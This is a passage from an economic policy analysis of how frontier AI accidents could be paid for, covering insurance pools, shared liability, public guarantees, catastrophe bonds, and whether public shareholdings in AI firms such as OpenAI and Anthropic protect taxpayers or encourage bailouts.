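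The law would need to define which accidents count. Trout suggests defining them by the size of the loss, the type of technical failure and the kind of threat. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) warns that people could dispute whether an event is an insurable "AI incident" at all. If hackers used a model for one step of a twenty-step attack, the developer's insurer and the victim's insurer could each argue that the other should pay.

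Compulsory insurance is easiest to enforce when someone can turn away the uninsured. According to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, nearly every major oil port refuses tankers without liability insurance, so Iran's oil exports plummeted when its tankers lost their cover. Cloud companies could similarly refuse to run frontier models from uninsured developers. But the tanker case also shows that insurers can halt a whole industry by withdrawing their cover.

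### Making rivals pay what a failed developer cannot

Ben Gil Friedman's *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (2025) proposes that when an accident costs more than the responsible developer can pay, the other frontier developers should cover the rest. Each would contribute according to its risk, calculated from measures such as its computing power, the size of its models and its AI revenue.

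Suppose a developer causes $100 billion of harm and can pay only $40 billion. Its four rivals owe the other $60 billion. If the formula assigns them 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the risk, they pay $24 billion, $18 billion, $12 billion and $6 billion.

Each developer would then have a reason to watch the others and to share safety tools, since a rival's accident could cost it billions. Friedman would exempt safety agreements between developers from competition law if necessary. But the formula would need to reward precautions, because a developer cannot lower its bill by testing more carefully if the formula counts only computing power, model size and revenue.

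A developer might be less careful if it expected its rivals to cover its losses. Friedman's main answer is that the rivals would owe nothing until the developer had used up its own money. He adds that careless developers already leave their unpaid losses to the public, so his scheme would move that burden to companies that can do something about it.

Waiting until a developer has run out of money could delay payments for years, because a bankruptcy court needs time to establish what the company can pay. Friedman also sees a case for keeping the developer in business if, for example, it is close to a safety breakthrough. Its rivals could pay earlier and treat the money as a loan. But the loan would help the developer's shareholders and lenders as well as the victims, so it would be a rescue funded by the industry instead of the public.

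### When one accident stops the whole industry

A pool that relies on its members' pledges is weakest when they are all in trouble at once. Five developers could pledge $20 billion each, for a total of $100 billion, but an accident at one could lead governments to suspend similar models everywhere or frighten customers away from all five, making it harder for them to pay.

Suppose a developer in serious trouble can pay only a quarter of any pledge it has not already funded. Three of the five developers sell only AI, and one of these causes the accident. The other two belong to corporate groups that make large profits from other businesses. The table shows how much money reaches the victims.

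| Money set aside beforehand | Only the responsible developer is in trouble | All AI sales stop | All AI sales stop and parent companies refuse to help |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $85bn | $55bn | $25bn |
| Half | $92.5bn | $77.5bn | $62.5bn |
| All | $100bn | $100bn | $100bn |

In the last column, the parent companies let their AI subsidiaries fail, and limited liability protects the rest of each group. A law could prevent this by requiring parents to guarantee their subsidiaries, which would add $30 billion in the first row without making anyone set money aside.

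Japan had a shutdown of this kind after Fukushima. Safety checks and public opposition kept reactors closed, and none operated between September 2013 and August 2015. The other nuclear companies still contributed to the compensation, but they could sell electricity from coal and gas plants and pass on much of the cost to customers. A developer that sells only AI would have no such income during a shutdown.

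Collecting the money in instalments makes the problem worse. If Anthropic's sales stopped completely and it kept honouring its computing contracts, its roughly $248 billion of cash would last only a little over two years. A scheme that spread a $20 billion pledge over seven years, as Price-Anderson does, might collect less than half of it.

Regulators should check what backs the reserves. A fund invested in Nvidia shares would lose value just when victims needed the money, and a guarantee from a bank that had lent heavily to data centres might be little better. US government bonds are safer because their value does not depend on the AI industry.

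### Charging for a public guarantee

The government could cover losses too large for developers and insurers, and charge developers for this cover in advance. For example, the developers and their insurers might pay the first $20 billion of any accident and the government the next $80 billion. If there were a 0.5% chance each year of an accident that used the government's full $80 billion, the developers would together owe an average of $400 million a year. A developer that made such an accident less likely would pay less.

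Trout and colleagues argue that a government cannot credibly refuse to help after a catastrophe, so it should ask for something in return beforehand. Besides premiums, it could demand better security and more openness about risks. It could also use classified tests that no private company could run to check whether a model would help someone build a weapon, and give insurers summary scores.

The guarantee should pay victims but not cover the losses of the developer's shareholders and lenders. A written promise to victims would then make the developer's borrowing cheaper only by reducing the claims that compete with the lenders' claims.

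Governments find it hard to keep charging for a disaster that has not happened. From 1996 to 2006, more than 90% of US banks paid nothing for deposit insurance, because Congress had largely barred the FDIC from charging sound banks while its fund was above a target. The fund ran out of money in 2009, and the FDIC made banks pay three years of premiums in advance.

Some existing guarantees have no premium. The US Department of Energy covers the companies that run its nuclear facilities for up to $16.6 billion per accident, so taxpayers would bear the whole cost. The department relies on penalties for safety violations to keep these contractors careful.

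Congress may not be interested in a guarantee for AI until after a disaster. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) describes public cover as the option best able to handle extreme losses but the least politically likely in the near term, because no large AI loss has yet forced the government to act. If Congress does wait for a disaster, developers will have paid no premiums towards the cost of the first one.

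### Minimum capital, trusts and catastrophe bonds

A regulator could require each developer to hold $20 billion as a condition of training frontier models. Under a capital requirement like a bank's, the developer would keep control of the money, and suppliers could claim it in a bankruptcy. Putting the money in a trust for victims would solve both problems but cost more. If investors expected a 12% return on the developer's money and the trust earned 4% on government bonds, holding $20 billion there would cost $1.6 billion a year. Anthropic could afford that, but a start-up could not, so the requirement would need to grow with the danger of a developer's models.

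With a catastrophe bond, outside investors provide the money. Insurers have used these bonds since the 1990s, mostly for hurricanes and earthquakes. Investors pay into a special-purpose vehicle, which keeps the money in safe assets, and the company seeking cover pays them interest. If a specified disaster happens, the vehicle pays some or all of the money to the company, and the investors lose that amount. Otherwise, they get their money back when the bond ends.

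Gabriel Weil and D. Reti propose catastrophe bonds for AI in *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (AI Frontiers, 2026). They guess that investors would expect to lose an average of 2% of their money a year and would want 10–14% interest. At those rates, five developers each paying $10 million a year could support $350 million to $500 million of cover. Each developer's interest rate would vary with an independent index of its safety practices. In *AI Risk Bonds* (2026), Papyshev, Chan and Migliorini propose a similar instrument for current systems that behave unpredictably, with higher yields for riskier systems.

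Catastrophe bonds pass the first four tests of a believable promise, and a collapse of the AI industry would not destroy the money behind them. But they are small compared with the possible losses, since even $500 million would cover only 0.5% of a $100 billion accident. Reti and Weil think the market could grow to $3–5 billion within years. A $20 billion bond, however, would exceed the record total for catastrophe bonds covering all kinds of risk, which *Modelling and valuation of catastrophe bonds across multiple regions* (2025) reports as $17.2 billion.

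Investors like hurricane bonds partly because a hurricane rarely moves the stock market. An AI catastrophe probably would, so investors would lose money on the bond and on any AI shares they own at the same time. Reti and Weil suggest that investors could offset this by betting against technology shares, though that would add to the cost.

The bond also needs a trigger, a rule for when it pays. A court judgment against the developer would be accurate but slow. A measurable event, such as an AI system gaining access to more computing than it should have, would be faster but might do no harm. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* concludes that the market has not formed because nobody has found an accepted trigger. An outage may be a poor trigger, because a model could go offline for a day with few insured losses, and an unnoticed flaw could cost billions without any outage.

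Reti and Weil argue that if nobody bought the bonds at a plausible price, this would suggest that AI is more dangerous than developers or regulators assumed. But investors might also decline to buy because they didn't understand the bonds' trigger. Trout and colleagues point out that somebody still has to study the risk before selling a bond, so the market cannot replace inspections and safety tests.

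### Pricing a loss that has never happened

Insurance, public guarantees and catastrophe bonds all require an estimate of how likely a catastrophe is. AI Frontiers' *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* calls the lack of historical data the core difficulty. The law professor Daniel Schwarcz and the cybersecurity scholar Josephine Wolff doubt that insurers can tell a careful developer from a careless one, because insurers have struggled to do this for cyber risks.

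Trout replies that every new risk starts without loss records. In the 1970s, nuclear insurers estimated about one serious incident per 400 reactor-years (one reactor operating for one year), which proved roughly right. A government report at the time estimated one per 20,000. With 70 reactors running, that meant a serious incident about every six years by the insurers' estimate and every 286 years by the government's.

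He thinks AI is in some ways easier to assess than nuclear power was, because experts can cheaply attack a live model to see how it fails, which they could never do with a reactor. Insurers can also refuse to cover a developer that lacks certain safeguards, even if they can't calculate how much each safeguard is worth. Many cyber insurers already demand that customers protect their accounts with more than a password.

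A nuclear reactor built in 1975 worked in much the same way in 1985, but the length of the tasks AI agents can complete doubles about every four months, according to evidence that Trout and colleagues cite. A test from last year may therefore be a poor guide to this year's model. Trout's review of other catastrophes finds that insurers price a danger fairly well once they know they are covering it, but very badly when nobody has thought of it. For example, they charged too little for terrorism before September 2001 and for business closures before the coronavirus pandemic.

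Insurers could still set crude premiums based on how much computing power a developer uses and how widely it sells its models. These premiums would make rapid expansion more expensive, but they would not reward a developer for better safeguards.

Misjudging the chance of a catastrophe matters more as the amount of cover grows. If one expert puts the yearly chance at 1% and another at 5%, the premium for $2 billion of cover is either $20 million or $100 million before the insurer's costs and profit, and a frontier developer could pay either. For $100 billion of cover, the premium would be $1 billion or $5 billion, and an insurer that wrongly charged the lower amount could fail along with the developer. A mutual insurer could therefore start with a few billion dollars of cover and raise the limit as its inspectors learned more, but until then the public would still be exposed to most of a very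 large loss.

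## Whether public shares in AI companies protect taxpayers

If the public bears some of an AI developer's losses, it could ask for part of the gains in return. In 2026, several politicians and executives suggested that the public should own shares in AI companies. The shares could pay out a lot if the companies thrive, but they would be worth little just after a failure. Owning them might also make the government more willing to rescue a company.

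| | Who holds the shares | What the public pays | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gift to a public fund | the government | nothing | OpenAI's reported offer |
| Gift to individuals | citizens | nothing | Elon Musk's promise of a SpaceX share for every American child |
| Taken by law | the government | nothing | Bernie Sanders's bill |
| Taken in a rescue | the government | the cost of the rescue | General Motors in 2009 |

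When a company issues new shares to the public for free, its existing shareholders, some of whom are pension savers, pay because they now own a smaller part of the company.

### The proposals as of December 2026

OpenAI has suggested giving the US government 5% of its shares, according to a Financial Times report cited in *OpenAI proposes 5% stake for US government amid Washington pressure* (Avcioglu, 2026). Under the proposal, Anthropic, Google and Meta would give similar stakes to the same public fund. OpenAI's stake would have been worth about $42.6 billion at its March valuation of $852 billion. At its latest valuation of $1.25 trillion, the stake would be worth $62.5 billion, or about $180 per American. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly offers the Trump administration a five percent stake* describes the talks as "conceptual" and says the plan might need an act of Congress. No agreement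 appears to have followed.

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, wants the public to own half of each large AI company. His *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* would require a company with more than $200 million in yearly AI revenue to double its number of shares by issuing new ones to a public fund. A seven-member commission would vote the fund's shares and choose directors, who could put public safety or workers' welfare ahead of profit.

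Senator Bernie Sanders's office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that the fund could pay every American more than $1,000 a year, which would take about $350 billion annually. According to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026), Sanders expects the money to come from dividends but acknowledged that many AI companies are unprofitable. The companies would have to pay out about $700 billion a year, because the fund would own only half of their shares.

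The bill would also make companies separate their AI businesses from their other businesses. Google DeepMind could then no longer count on Google's advertising profits to help pay for an accident, so victims could be worse off.

BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) lists one sponsor and no action since the Senate sent the bill to its finance committee in June. The bill will lapse in January, as will the House resolution against bailouts. Sanders could reintroduce it in the new Congress, but it would need the president's signature or a two-thirds majority in each chamber.

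President Trump supports public stakes in principle but has not published a plan for AI developers. In June he said that "pieces could be given to the American public". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to put the shares in savings accounts for children, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick preferred a government fund, according to a Semafor report cited in TAG24's *Bernie Sanders calls for 50% public stake in AI giants*.

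Trump discussed a government stake in Nvidia in November, after the company's board reinstated its chief executive. He said it was "probably not too late" for the government to own part of the company, according to Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’*. EconoTimes' *Trump Weighs U.S. Government Stake in Nvidia After Intel Deal* (2026) reports that by 1 December he had not raised the idea with Nvidia, and nobody had announced a size, price or date. But his administration has already acquired stakes in 41 companies, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*.

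Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in September that "the government and the public needs to have a stake", according to a clip quoted by Rupar (2026). He said this was why Anthropic had supported regulation, so he may have meant a say in decisions rather than shares.

The next month Anthropic promised 5% of its shares to a "public benefit fund", subject to shareholder approval, according to The National's *Anthropic commits 5% stake to 'public benefit fund' amid growing AI backlash* (2026). The stake would be worth about $90 billion, based on a $1.8 trillion valuation that includes shares Anthropic may issue later, reported in Business Today's *Dario Amodei vows to resist business pressure on AI safety*. But Anthropic would own the fund. If Anthropic went bankrupt, the fund's Anthropic shares would probably be worthless, and creditors could try to claim anything else the fund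 held.

### Why an owner might pay for a rescue

A government that owned 5% of OpenAI could lose its stake but, like any other shareholder, would have no legal duty to pay OpenAI's lenders, suppliers or victims. Sanders's office relies on this when it says that the companies, not the federal government, would bear any fall in their value. It is right about the companies' debts, but if their value fell, the public would still lose part of the fund, and perhaps a yearly payment that families had come to rely on.

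The bill also has a "no bailout" clause, which forbids using the fund's money to save an insolvent AI company but does not stop Congress from using other money.

Gautam Mukunda, who teaches leadership at the Yale School of Management, thinks political pressure would matter more than the law. In *Sam Altman offers a Trojan Horse to American taxpayers*, he argues that politicians would want to keep OpenAI's share price up before every election, and that anyone with a phone could check it. He sees the gift of shares as cheap insurance that OpenAI would buy before it needed a rescue. Daniel Horowitz, writing from the right in The Blaze (2026), similarly predicts that the government would justify each favour or bailout as protecting the public's investment.

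A small public stake could lead a government to rescue a developer it would otherwise let fail. In the earlier example, a rescue cost the public $50 billion, and a good bankruptcy procedure cut the cost of failure to $45 billion, so the government could credibly refuse a rescue. If the government owned 5% of the developer, and the developer would be worth $200 billion after a rescue that spared its shareholders, the rescue would save $10 billion of public shares. Its net cost would fall to $40 billion, less than the $45 billion cost of failure, so the government would choose it.

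Lenders would foresee this and become careless, which would raise the yearly chance of failure from 4% to 12% and the public's average cost from $1.8 billion to $4.8 billion a year. Even if the government could sell a $42.5 billion gift at full value, the extra $3 billion a year would use up the money in about 14 years. If the public owned half the developer, a rescue would look profitable because it would save $100 billion of the public's shares.

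Public ownership could weaken safety rules in the same way. If delaying a dangerous model cut $34 billion from a developer's value, a government with 5% of the shares would lose $1.7 billion, and one with half would lose $17 billion. To prevent this, Sanders's bill would allow the fund's directors to put safety first. But the commission would also have to promote "financial solvency", and voters might object to a safety rule that reduced their payments.

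Mukunda's argument is weaker for a 5% stake, because the government already taxes corporate profits at 21%, which gives it a larger claim on a profitable developer's earnings than a 5% shareholder would have. Many voters also own shares. A small stake would mainly make the government's financial interest more visible, whereas a 50% stake would also make it much larger.

### General Motors and Intel

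The US Treasury put roughly $50 billion into General Motors and received about 61% of the reorganised company in return. It had recovered about $39 billion by the time it sold its last shares in December 2013, so it lost more than $10 billion. On the AIG rescue, however, the Treasury and the Federal Reserve reported a combined gain of $22.7 billion. Shares taken in a rescue can therefore recover much of the cost, or even make a profit, but taxpayers must first put their money at risk.

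The government rescued General Motors before it owned shares in the company, so the case can't show whether ownership makes a rescue more likely. It does provide some evidence about whether ownership affects regulation. Faulty ignition switches in the company's cars could shut off the engine and disable the airbags, and its compensation fund eventually accepted claims for 124 deaths. The federal safety regulator considered opening a formal investigation in 2007 and again in 2010, but declined both times. The government owned shares only the second time, so the regulator's inaction can be explained without ownership.

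The Intel stake is closer to what Trump has in mind for Nvidia. In August 2025 the government agreed to pay $8.9 billion for 9.9% of Intel. Of that, $5.7 billion was grants it had already awarded but not paid, and $3.2 billion came from a programme for secure chips, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Floats US Government Stake in NVIDIA* (2026). Taxpayers got shares in return for money that Intel had expected to receive without giving up equity.

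The return appears to have been excellent. Artvoice's *OpenAI Has Proposed Giving The US Government A 5% Stake* valued the holding at $67 billion in July 2026, more than seven times its cost, but gave no source for the figure. The gain is also unrealized, and whether the government can keep it depends heavily on demand for AI chips.

Primack (2026), in *USA Inc. could become Nvidia's next big shareholder*, describes papers prepared for Intel's board and made public through a shareholder lawsuit. According to these papers, a government lawyer warned Intel's finance chief against the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation". The papers also include advice to directors to consider the benefits of "having a friend in this administration", including its help in finding customers.

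The papers support Mukunda's view that companies expect favours from a government that owns their shares. But they come from one side of the deal, and the full notes of the board's meetings remain sealed. Intel has not needed a rescue since the deal, so nobody has yet seen whether the government would pay to protect its shares.

Nvidia's shares rose nearly 5% after Semafor reported that officials wanted people to take Trump's interest in a stake seriously, according to NDTV Profit's *'Should Take Seriously'*. Giving the government free shares would have reduced the value of existing ones, so investors may have expected the government to pay for its shares or to treat the company well afterwards. But one day's price change is weak evidence, since other news could have caused it.

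### Shares compared with safe assets

A 5% stake in a company worth $850 billion is worth $42.5 billion. The table compares this stake with $42.5 billion in safe assets such as government bonds.

| What happens to the company | Public's shares | Safe assets |
|---|---|---|
| Its value doubles | $85bn | $42.5bn |
| Its value halves | $21.3bn | $42.5bn |
| It fails and its shareholders lose everything | nothing | $42.5bn |

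If the failure also costs the public $50 billion, a government with safe assets has to find another $7.5 billion, while one with shares has to find the whole $50 billion. (The federal government could get much the same protection by selling the shares and reducing its debt, which would leave it more room to borrow in a crisis.)

Shares should earn more on average than safe assets. At 12% a year, $42.5 billion of shares would grow to about $75 billion in five years, compared with $52 billion for safe assets earning 4%. Shares are therefore a poor way to prepare for the industry's failure, although they are a good way to share in its success. The stake would be more useful if the developer survived an accident, though the developer's share price would probably have fallen by then.

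OpenAI is unlikely to offer safe assets instead, because $42.5 billion would be about a third of what it had on its balance sheet in September, while giving away new shares would cost it no cash. The government could accept the shares and sell them gradually. If it sold a fifth of the original shares each year at a constant price and held the proceeds in safe assets, it would have $25.5 billion after three years, and would keep that money even if OpenAI then failed.

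Selling shares may be hard while OpenAI is private, and large sales could push down the price. Officials would also face criticism if they sold before the price rose sharply. Under Sanders's bill, the fund's yearly payments must not require it to sell shares, which works against gradual selling.

### Terms that would weaken the objections

A law could cancel all shares in a developer, including the public's, whenever the government rescued it. In the example, a rescue would then save no public shares and would again cost more than letting the developer fail, so the government could credibly refuse. Congress could later repeal the law, but it would have to do so openly, and the repeal would also benefit private shareholders.

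Shares without votes would make it harder for officials to interfere in the company's business. But the government would still have an interest in the share price, and Intel's directors expected help from the government even though it had no seat on their board. Giving up votes would also defeat one of Sanders's main aims, letting the public block dangerous decisions.

A fund could limit its stake in any one company and spread its money widely. Norway's public fund owns at most 10% of any listed company, according to TAG24. Owning 5% of every AI developer would not spread the risk enough, because a fall in demand for AI would hurt them all. Even a fund that tracked the American stock market would depend heavily on AI, so it would also need bonds and foreign shares.

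The fund also needs a manager who has no role in regulating AI or deciding on rescues. A published timetable for selling shares would make it harder for a president to delay a sale before an election. The commissioners in Sanders's bill would have some independence, since the president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. But the bill gives them conflicting goals, and they would have to vote on the business decisions of competing companies. The American Action Forum objects that directors with the same instructions could coordinate rival companies, even though the bill forbids it.

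If individuals were given the shares directly, no official would manage them, but many more voters would have a reason to want a rescue, and the reason would be stronger the more they received. Musk's promise of one SpaceX share for each of about 73 million American children was worth $146 per child when he made it, which is unlikely to make many parents demand a bailout. A family of four that received $4,000 a year from Sanders's fund would have much more to lose.
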